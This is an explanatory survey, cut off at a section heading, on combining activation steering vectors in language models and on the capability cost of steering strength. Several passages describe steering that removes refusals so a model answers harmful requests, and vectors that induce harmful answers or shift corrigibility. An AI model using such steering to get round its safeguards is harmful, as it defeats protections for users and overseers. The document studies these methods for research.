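# Combining several behavioural controls in one language model without retraining, and what control strength costs in capability

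## Behavioural controls and what combining them means

A language model that works as a therapy assistant should be warm towards patients without being sycophantic (agreeing with them regardless of the facts). Warmth and sycophancy are *attributes*, which are properties of the output that someone may want to raise or lower. The therapy assistant needs more warmth and less sycophancy in the same reply. A *control* is any mechanism that changes one attribute while the model runs, such as an instruction in the prompt or a small adjustment to the numbers the model computes on its way to the next word. Combining controls means applying several of them to one output, with the aim that each attribute ends up at the level its own control would produce alone. This often fails because one control changes the effect of another, which is called *interference*.

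Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, give the example of a therapy patient who feels low and wants to eat ice cream to cheer up. Without any control, the model allows some ice cream and warns against overdoing it. With sycophancy turned up, it agrees without the warning and offers little comfort. With warmth turned up as well, it comforts the patient but still agrees. With warmth up and sycophancy down, it gives the reply a therapist might want, which is understanding but weighs the drawbacks and suggests something healthier. A few sample replies prove little, and there is reason to expect warmth and sycophancy to increase together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models fine-tuned to sound warmer also affirmed users' false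 beliefs more often.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model then picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Most current models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers.

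Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the model in a way that makes steering easy to follow. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which then passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts compute a result from the current vector and add it to that vector. At any point, then, the vector is the embedding plus everything added so far, and Elhage and colleagues call it the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary (the logits), and then converts these scores into probabilities.

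The numbers in the stream are *activations*, which differ for every input. Training sets the *weights*, which then stay the same across inputs. Steering changes the activations but not the weights.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector that an engineer adds has the same form as a layer's output. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. An intervention at a single layer can therefore influence everything the model computes in later layers.

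### Making a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a direction in the residual stream that shifts one attribute when added during generation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made one from two words. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer in both runs, and subtracted the "Hate" record from the "Love" record. When they added the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because", the model produced a declaration of love instead of an insult. They call this method *activation addition*. They also tested a vector for the topic of weddings at each layer of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose residual stream has 1,600 dimensions. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without the vector.

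The two prompts in a single pair also differ in incidental ways. "Love" and "Hate" differ in feeling, but also in spelling and in the phrases they usually open. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question followed by an answer letter, which matches the behaviour in one prompt and its opposite in the other. The method records the residual stream at that letter, takes the difference within each pair, and averages the differences to get a vector. Whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applies the procedure to 40 datasets and shuffles which letter stands for the behaviour, since the vector might otherwise encode little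 more than the difference between "A" and "B".

Written out, the recipe has two lines:

v = (mean activation on examples with the attribute) − (mean activation on examples without it)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer for the current token, h′ is the steered version that the next layer receives, and α is the *strength*.

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions. Two warm replies give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3) at some layer, and two cold replies to the same messages give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The warm mean is (4, 2) and the cold mean is (2, 1), so v = (2, 1). A new message then gives h = (1, 3). With α = 1, the steered stream is (1, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 4). With α = 0.5 it is (2, 3.5), a weaker push towards warmth, and with α = −1 it is (−1, 2), a push towards coldness. For a given α, the shift is the same whatever h is, so a reply that was already going to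 be warm gets as large a push as a cold one.

Researchers choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. How well a vector works depends heavily on the attribute. In the larger model, at layer 13, their vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to let developers change the model) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and lowered it to 0.45 at strength −1. The sycophancy vector worked poorly on the same kind of test. Subtracting it lowered the score from the unsteered model's 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60.

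Researchers compute and scale these vectors differently. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, average over all the tokens of full written replies, while Panickssery and colleagues use one answer letter. Ogasawara and colleagues keep each vector's own length, while Panickssery and colleagues scale the vectors for all their behaviours to a common length before applying a strength. A strength of 1 is therefore not the same dose in every paper.

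All of this assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the hypothesis that a model represents an attribute as a direction in its activation space. Where this is only approximately true, the difference of two means gives imprecise control over the attribute.

The obvious way to control two attributes at once is *plain addition*, which adds both vectors to h, each scaled by its own strength: h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂. Turner and colleagues motivate this with a thought experiment about a model trained on text by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, yet prompting may never produce eloquent mathematics because none of the training text combined the two. Activating both sets of machinery directly might produce it.

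Controls can also act in other places. Prompting puts the requirement into words before the model starts to write. Decoding methods change the probabilities of the next token before the software picks one, without changing the model's computation. Weight methods change the model itself, for instance by adding the difference between a fine-tuned copy's weights and the original weights.

### What "without retraining" covers

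The phrase covers three quite different amounts of work.

In the strictest sense, "without retraining" means that nothing is trained. Prompts and difference-of-means vectors both meet this definition. *IDEEA* (2026), which presents a steering method of this kind, points out that such methods use graphics processors only to collect activations, with one forward pass per example. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one processor to make a vector, compared with ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. That is a modest saving for a single attribute on a small model, and someone still has to search for a layer and strength that suit the vector.

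A looser sense of "without retraining" allows training, but only of a small module around a frozen model. The module may be a *gate*, a rule or small trained function that sets whether and how strongly a control acts at each token. Ogasawara and colleagues describe MAT-Steer as learning one vector for each attribute, together with gates of this sort. They also discuss a method that trains a single classifier on the activations and steers along its gradients, in the direction that most raises the classifier's score for the wanted attributes. A module trained on several attributes together may need retraining when another is added.

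In the remaining sense, which matters most for combination, developers train once for each attribute and can then combine attributes without further training. Weight differences work this way. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contrasts activation steering, which makes no permanent change to the weights, with vectors in weight space that an engineer can add to a model or remove from it. Each weight-space vector requires one fine-tuning run. Ten attributes allow 1,023 different combinations even at fixed strengths, so ten runs replace 1,023. Steering vectors learned by gradient descent, one attribute at a time, also require one training run each, but that run takes less compute.

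Fine-tuning a model for one fixed set of attributes, and starting again when the set changes, falls outside all three senses. Comparisons still include fine-tuning as a baseline. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test 23 methods, including directions computed without optimisation, directions learned by optimisation, auxiliary networks that generate an intervention from a plain-language description, ordinary prompts, and two forms of fine-tuning.

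### Measuring one attribute, and several at once

An *attribute score* measures how strongly an output shows an attribute. Usually a judge model, a separate language model with a grading instruction, reads the output and assigns the score. The scales vary widely. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 grade from 1 to 10, Subbiah and colleagues use 0 to 100, and Yang and colleagues use three levels (absent, partial, clear). Another method takes less compute. It gives the model a two-option question instead of having it write a reply. The score is then the probability of the answer that matches the attribute or, as Tan and colleagues prefer, the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other. These scores are precise, but they don't measure the written replies that users get.

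An attribute score alone can rate a bad reply highly. A reply that repeats endearments for a whole page might score as very warm, and setting the strength too high does produce broken text. Researchers therefore also use a *coherence score*, which grades how fluent, relevant and intelligible the output is. Subbiah and colleagues grade it from 0 to 100 and require at least 75 when they tune a vector, where earlier work generally accepted 50. Yang and colleagues grade fluency separately from relevance to the instruction, which is sensible because a steered reply can be grammatical and still ignore the question.

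*Benchmark accuracy* measures abilities that the control should not affect. Common tests are MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), MATH (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions). A loss on any of these, or in coherence or helpfulness, is a *capability cost*. How much a benchmark can detect depends on how researchers run it. Panickssery and colleagues used a version of MMLU with two options per question, on which the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Steered scores across seven behaviours ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they interpreted as no significant effect. But guessing between two options scores 0.5, so the fall to 0.57, from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

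When several attributes are controlled at once, an average score can hide a failure on one of them. Subbiah and colleagues take one of their measures from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing. A judge grades the output on each of a user's preferences from −2 to +2, and the score is the mean. Suppose a user wants short sentences and a formal tone, and the unsteered text gets 0 on both. Adding two steering vectors raises the grade for short sentences to +2 and lowers the grade for formality to −2. The mean is still 0, as if the controls had done nothing, although one preference now has the highest possible grade and the other the lowest.

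Averages over inputs hide failures in the same way. A vector can produce a respectable mean shift even when it has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Tan and colleagues measured each vector's effect on every test question separately, and for several of their datasets the effect was the opposite of the one intended on almost half of the questions.

*Joint success*, the share of outputs in which every requested attribute reaches its target, is the measure that fits the therapy assistant. Separate success rates do not determine it. If half the replies are warm and half are free of sycophancy, joint success could be anywhere from zero, if no reply is both, to 50%, if the same replies are both. The Overall score in Yang and colleagues' suite is partly similar, because a zero on any component makes the whole score zero. Otherwise, it is the harmonic mean of the scores for attribute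 expression (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F), 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F). A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 0 thus gets 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. However, the Overall score covers only one attribute at a time, and the gap between separate and joint rates widens with each added attribute. If four attributes each succeed in 80% of outputs, joint success could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and would be about 41% if the successes were independent.

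## How strongly a control is applied, and what that costs

An engineer who adds even a single steering vector has to choose its strength. Too low a value barely changes the output, and too high a value makes it incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a case with a narrow range between the two. Vectors for harmful answers were added to sixteen layers of the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and its replies to 313 prompts were scored for coherence from 0 to 100. At strength 1, every reply scored above 50, but only one showed the targeted attribute. At strength 3, only 63 replies scored above 50. At strength 5, only 4 did, and the mean coherence score was about 4.

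### Little effect, a usable range, then collapse

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified language model. The simplified model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Adding αv then changes each token's logit in a straight line as α grows. Apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out, the rate is

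M(token) = (average log-probability of the token after contexts with the attribute) − (average after contexts without it)

Probabilities must add up to one, so a token gains only while its rate is above the average rate of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average climbs as the strength rises. Suppose the next word is "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic", with rates of 0, 2 and 3:

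| Strength | fine | happy | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises with strength from 10% to 49%, 91% and 99%, in an S-shaped curve. The probability of "happy" alone rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Around strength 2, the attribute is nearly certain to appear and the model's word choice can still vary. Beyond that, more strength barely makes the attribute more likely, but it keeps narrowing the word choice until the model repeats one word.

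Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved both shapes for the simplified model, then tested for them in eleven real models, using twelve attributes and topics such as joy, lying and mathematics. At each strength, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had a judge model mark whether the attribute was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions occurred when the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop and the output degenerated into punctuation. The strength at which a given word peaks also depends on the prompt, so a setting that suits one prompt can be too strong for another.

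Unlike the simplified model, real transformers rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, rescaling leaves only the direction of v, and the logits stop depending on the prompt. The model then gives the same few words whatever the user asked. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens under the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

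### The same number is not the same dose

A strength of 200 is not comparable to the strength of 3 that was already too much for Qwen3.5-27B, because the vectors differ in length. For the same reason, neither number can be compared with the settings of another method, cited in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), that preserved a model's abilities below 50.

Adding a vector v at strength α pushes the residual stream by α times the length of v, and the effect depends on how long the stream already is. For example, a vector of length 2 at strength 5 gives a push of length 10. That is half the stream's length if the stream has length 20 at an early layer, but only 5% if it has length 200 at a later layer. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes one source of confusion, but the effect still depends on whether an engineer adds the vector at one layer or sixteen, and to some tokens or all of them.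 Even two pushes of equal length at the same layer can have very different effects, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

The effect of strength also depends on the attribute. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured how 53 traits respond to strength in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used the method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which computes difference-of-means vectors from example replies that the model itself writes when prompted with a description of the trait. Zeng and colleagues raised the strength from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, at several layers, and had a judge model score each trait from 0 to 100.

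A trait counts as *natural* if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points at strength 2.5, and as *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. By this rule, Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, and gpt-oss-20b had 18 and 29. The score for hyperbole changed most in both models. Traits of a competent agent, such as resourcefulness, were all natural and gained only about 4 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 2 in gpt-oss-20b. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

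But a small gain is ambiguous. A trait that already scores 95 cannot gain more than 5 points, no matter how good its vector is. The gain also compares only the two ends of the range, averaged over the layers tested, so a trait that peaked at strength 1.5 and collapsed by 2.5 could seem barely to have changed. The judge scored only the trait, so the curves do not show which settings left the text intact.

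A full sweep of layers and strengths for Qwen3-8B took 9.6 hours per trait on one high-end graphics processor. Zeng and colleagues propose skipping the sweep for traits that already score 70 or more. The labels from this shortcut matched those from the full sweep for 49 of the 53 traits in that model. For the remaining traits, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the setting that produces the attribute most strongly while keeping lost quality within a fixed limit.

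### Why the cost grows with the square of the strength

Training shapes the later layers to handle the activations that ordinary text produces. A steering vector moves the activations away from those values, and the further they move, the less reliable the later layers become. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures this effect in Qwen3.6-27B, using vectors for honesty and compassion. With fixed-strength steering, higher strengths moved the activations further from their unsteered values, raised cross-entropy (a measure of how improbable a text is to a model), and lowered a judge's coherence scores. Two other methods kept the shift in the activations smaller and did not show the same steady rise in cross-entropy.

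For small shifts, a formula gives how much the output changes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a vector added just before the logits, and *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives it for one added at an earlier layer. After passing through the remaining layers, a shift δ changes the final vector by roughly Jδ, where J (the Jacobian) records how much each number in the final vector moves when each number at the steered layer moves slightly. Multiplying by the output matrix W gives the change in the logits, roughly WJδ.

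The usual measure of the resulting change in the next-token probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With no shift the divergence is zero, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope there is also zero. An expansion in powers of δ therefore has no constant term and no linear term, and begins with the squared one:

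KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ

Here p lists the unsteered probabilities, and F measures how sensitive the output is to a shift in each direction. Entesari and colleagues interpret the right-hand side as half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the right-hand side is zero.

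With δ = αv, the cost becomes ½α²vᵀFv. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reaches the same expression, with an error that grows as α³. Doubling the strength quadruples the cost but, for shifts this small, only doubles the wanted effect. Halving the strength therefore halves the effect but cuts the cost by three quarters, which favours the weakest setting that produces enough of the effect.

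F also explains why shifts of equal length can disturb the output by different amounts. Wang and colleagues use it to find the shift that changes an attribute by a given amount while disturbing the output least. If q is the direction along which the attribute rises fastest, this shift runs along F⁻¹q (with a suitable substitute where F has no inverse), which tilts q towards directions to which the output is less sensitive. They tested this on verb forms, such as turning "run" into "runs", and compared methods at equal changes in the probability of the wanted form. The method of Panickssery and colleagues disturbed the probabilities of all other tokens more than theirs did, by a median factor of 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 in Qwen3-8B, though in about 30% of cases it disturbed them less. The test also changed only a verb ending at one position, so the results may not hold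 for a change of tone across a whole reply.

The formula fails once the shift is large. Take two tokens with a probability of 50% each, and let steering raise the logit of one of them. For a rise of 0.2, the formula gives a divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one of 0.005, which is correct to three decimals. For a rise of 1, it gives 0.125, but the exact value is 0.111. For a rise of 10, it gives 12.5, but the true value is only 0.69, which is its upper limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, and in all eleven models it followed a U-shaped curve near zero strength and flattened out at large strengths. At those large strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt, so the flat curve is not a sign that the model has kept its capability.

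Reply length causes a different problem, because the formula treats the preceding text as fixed, but during generation each steered token becomes part of the context for the next one. The effect of steering on a whole reply is therefore a sum over contexts that the steered model has written. Entesari and colleagues prove that their approximation holds for small shifts and a fixed reply length, but their bound on the error at any one position includes the shifts at all the other positions, so it loosens as replies get longer.

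Finally, KL divergence measures all change, including the change the engineer wanted. A model cannot adopt a warmer tone without changing its probabilities. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, every change does harm because that model fits its training data perfectly. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, and a few of the MMLU scores that Panickssery and colleagues measured rose slightly under steering.

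### Minimising collateral damage

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, a method that chooses the shift by optimisation. The method fixes how strongly the steered activation must express the attribute, then searches for the activation that meets this requirement and disturbs everything else least.

COAST first scales the activation h and the attribute's direction d to length 1. The steered activation x must also have length 1, and its cosine similarity with d must equal a chosen target c. For any other feature of the text, with direction f, steering changes the reading by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all features gives the collateral damage, (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list every feature in a model, so Nguyen and colleagues substitute the average of hhᵀ over 100,000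 tokens of ordinary web text. The problem is then:

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c

It helps to picture a globe with d at the north pole. The target c fixes a latitude, and every point on that latitude expresses the attribute equally. Rotating h straight towards the pole, a procedure known as Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), reaches the nearest point on the latitude:

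x₀ = c·d + √(1 − c²)·u

where u is the part of h at right angles to d, scaled to length 1. If all directions are equally costly, x₀ is the best answer. If they are not, COAST starts at x₀ and moves along the latitude to reduce the damage. It computes the gradient 2Σ(x − h), removes the parts that point along x and d (which would lead off the latitude), and takes a step in the opposite direction.

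In three dimensions, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and c = 0.6, and suppose that a change in the third coordinate does ten times as much damage as an equal change in the second. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Every candidate changes the first coordinate by the same amount, so we can leave that coordinate out, and the damage from slerp is 0.1 × 0.12² + 0.16² ≈ 0.027. The point (0.6, 0.33, 0.73) expresses the attribute just as strongly, but its damage is about 0.012 because most of its change is in the second coordinate.

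Nguyen and colleagues prove that a continuous version of the descent, started from x₀, ends at the best point on the whole latitude, but in their experiments they take a single step. They also derive an exact solution, x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σh − (μ/2)d), in which the length and similarity conditions determine λ and μ. This solution requires searching for the right λ, and they prefer the quicker approximation.

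The choice of Σ is open to question. It penalises movement more in directions where ordinary activations are large, on the reasoning that the model uses those directions most. If the aim were to keep activations within their usual range, roughly the opposite weighting would make sense, because a step of a given size is less unusual where activations already vary widely. The case for Σ therefore has to rest on experiments. On Qwen2.5-14B, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the data points are plain addition and COAST at different strengths, and raising the strength increases the damage and lowers the accuracy, so many other measures of the size of the shift would probably correlate with accuracy too.

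The main tests used four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attribute was refusal, and the success rate was the share of harmful test requests that the steered model answered. To measure capability, Nguyen and colleagues used 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary vector addition reached a success rate of 30–40%, but accuracy fell by 10–20%. COAST kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models, with an advantage over ordinary addition of up to 20% at equal success rates. It slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%.

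COAST shares most of that advantage with Slerp. Averaged over all strengths, its accuracy was within about 0.3 points of Slerp's in every model, and its success rate ranged from 0.7 points below Slerp's to 2.1 points above. The clearest gain was on GSM8K, where COAST scored higher in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The two methods therefore protect accuracy mainly through something they have in common, possibly that both preserve the activation's length or that both adjust the target for each token.

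That adjustment also limits what the results cover. For each token, the experiments multiply c by the size of the activation's existing similarity with d. Since c is never above 1, an activation with a similarity of 0.3 can only end up between −0.3 and 0.3. This suits removing or reversing an attribute, but the experiments do not test strengthening one, such as making a therapy assistant warmer than it already is.

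### Fluency, helpfulness and unrelated abilities

A single capability score combines losses that can occur separately. Suppose an assistant with a warmth vector is asked whether a medicine is safe with alcohol. If the reply is garbled, the model has lost fluency. If the reply is kind and well written but never answers the question, the model has lost helpfulness. The reply could also be fluent, kind and correct even though the vector makes the model worse at arithmetic, which the user couldn't tell from that conversation.

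Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, scored some of these costs separately. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Auto Steer takes a description of the wanted behaviour, generates examples with and without that behaviour, picks the features that differ between them, and sets the features' strengths automatically. The researchers applied it to 14 behaviours while two Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

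| Model | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

These are large losses for a modest average change in behaviour. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, so the smaller model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. Part of the drop may come from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge, since a reply without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. The results also cover only the strengths that Auto Steer picked, and a weaker setting might have caused a much smaller loss. A plain instruction in the prompt caused no loss, though it changed behaviour less.

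The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Steering the 8B model towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering it towards an educational style reduced accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing, and coherence to 1.7. Steering it towards humour resulted in lower coherence than the educational style (1.4) but higher accuracy (32.2%).

Across individual replies, coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 in both models. Each answer was marked right or wrong, which limits how closely accuracy can track a five-point coherence score. Average accuracy did rise with coherence, from 30–35% for the least coherent replies to 70–90% for the most coherent. But a coherence score is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge. Even under Auto Steer, the 70B model answered more questions correctly than the unsteered 8B model, though its prose was less coherent.

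A model can stop being helpful when the attribute is at its strongest. At the extreme strengths that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, it produces words that fit the attribute but are unrelated to the prompt.

Steering also harms some abilities more than others. In Llama-3.2-3B, choosing COAST over Slerp raised the GSM8K score from 60.3 to 62.6 but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 75.0 to 73.9. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its case studies, a steering method could shift activations in a consistent direction across inputs and still damage other abilities, and the damage appeared to depend on how much the shift overlapped with directions that matter for those abilities. The evidence on coding is less direct. Entesari and colleagues include a code-generation benchmark, MBPP+, but they steer towards a higher reward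 on that task, so a good result does not show how a warmth vector would affect a model's code.

Two studies from 2024 already showed these trade-offs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) adjusted features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Sprejer and colleagues, coherence degraded at extreme settings, and steering worked much better for some features than for others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a finding by Stickland and colleagues that strong steering in some cases harmed a model about as much as halving its pre-training compute.

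## Adding several steering vectors at once

A single steering vector works within a range of strengths, and above that range the text breaks down. Two vectors used together both shift the same residual stream, so strengths that are each safe alone can be too high in combination. How quickly this happens depends on the scaling of the vectors and the layers where they are added.

### Variants of plain addition

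With n vectors at one layer, plain addition becomes:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The strengths are fixed, so an engineer can compute the sum once, and n controls then take no more work during generation than one.

The vectors may differ a lot in length. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared vectors for personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector changed from layer to layer. At equal strengths, the longest vector dominates the sum. Rescaling each vector to length 1 prevents this:

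h′ = h + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, with uᵢ = vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Averaging divides the sum by the number of vectors:

h′ = h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ) / n

The engineer can also add each vector at a layer of its own. If lᵢ is the layer for vector i, then

h′ = h + αᵢvᵢ at layer lᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

The later vectors then go into a stream that the earlier ones have already altered, although the engineer measured them on an unaltered stream.

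Finally, every vector can be added at every layer. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline. It computes a separate unit-length vector for each attribute at each layer and multiplies all of them by the same strength.

### How the combined push grows

Take n vectors of length 1, add them at strength 1, and suppose that every pair has cosine similarity c. The length of the sum is

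‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖ = √(n + n(n − 1)c)

The sum of four orthogonal steering vectors of unit length has length √4 = 2, so adding all four moves the residual stream twice as far as adding one. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the stream moves √(4 + 12 × 0.3) = √7.6 ≈ 2.76 times as far.

Overlap also changes how far the stream moves along each vector's own direction. When the vectors are orthogonal, that distance is 1, as the engineer intended. With similarities of 0.3, it is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, because each of the other three vectors adds 0.3. Negative similarity shortens that distance. Ghasemi's team measured a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone at one layer. Adding these two at length 1 moves the stream only 0.55 along each direction, about half the intended distance.

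Averaging the four vectors has the same effect as dividing every strength by four. The total length falls from 2 to 0.5 in the orthogonal case and from 2.76 to 0.69 in the overlapping one, so either result is shorter than one vector alone. The direction of the sum doesn't change, however, and each control weakens in exact proportion to the total.

The quadratic approximation from the previous section, in which a small shift δ costs about ½δᵀFδ, shows what the combination adds. For two vectors, δ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂, and the cost is

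½α₁²v₁ᵀFv₁ + ½α₂²v₂ᵀFv₂ + α₁α₂v₁ᵀFv₂

The first two terms are the capability loss each vector causes alone. The last is a cross term, which appears only when both vectors are applied and may be positive or negative. There is one cross term for every pair, so four vectors have six and ten vectors have 45. If the output were equally sensitive to every direction, the capability loss would grow with the squared length of the vectors' sum. Four orthogonal unit vectors would then cause four times as much loss as one, and four unit vectors with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.3 would cause 7.6 times as much.

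Real models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so orthogonal vectors can still have a cross term. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and let F have 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two. Each vector alone causes a capability loss of ½ × 2 = 1. Adding both causes a loss of 3, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. Subtracting v₂ instead of adding it reduces the combined loss to 1.

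Placing the vectors at different layers does not remove the cross term either. For small shifts, the changes the two vectors cause in the logits still add up, and squaring their sum still produces a product of the two. The size of that product does change, because each vector now passes through a different set of layers before reaching the output.

### Merged vectors and separate layers

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of these variants in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviours: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and sycophancy about politics. They made each vector from 500 two-option questions and measured how often the model picked the answer that matched the behaviour on held-out questions. When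 used alone, every vector except the one for sycophancy worked in both directions.

They then merged all five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, summing or averaging the vectors, using each vector's best individual strength or a strength of 1, and adding or subtracting the result. Most versions failed, and only myopia showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Even for myopia, one subtracted version raised the score when it should have lowered it. For immigration, adding the merged vector tended to lower the score and subtracting it tended to raise it, the reverse of what they intended. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

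A second experiment added each vector at a different layer: myopia at 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and immigration at 15, all multiplied by the same strength. Steering for myopia and wealth seeking now worked about as well as it had with each vector alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were weak and erratic, and agreeableness moved in the wrong direction at small strengths. Sycophancy did not change, but it had not changed when steered alone either. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

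Merging the vectors mostly failed, but injecting them separately worked for two of the five behaviours. Later papers often omit this distinction. Ghasemi's team cite the study as evidence that plain addition fails as the number of attributes grows, but van der Weij and colleagues always combined all five behaviours. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, mention that the merged vectors failed but not that the separate ones partly succeeded.

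The comparison between the two experiments is also uneven because they covered different numbers of strengths. The separate-injection experiment used 81 shared strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05, while the merging experiment used only one setting for each merged vector. Averaging five vectors at strength 1 leaves each with a strength of 0.2, but the best individual strengths for adding at layer 15 ranged from 0.5 to 2. The averages may therefore have been too weak, and the sums at full strength too strong. Testing the merged vectors at a range of strengths might have revealed a setting in between that worked.

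### Choosing a layer for each attribute

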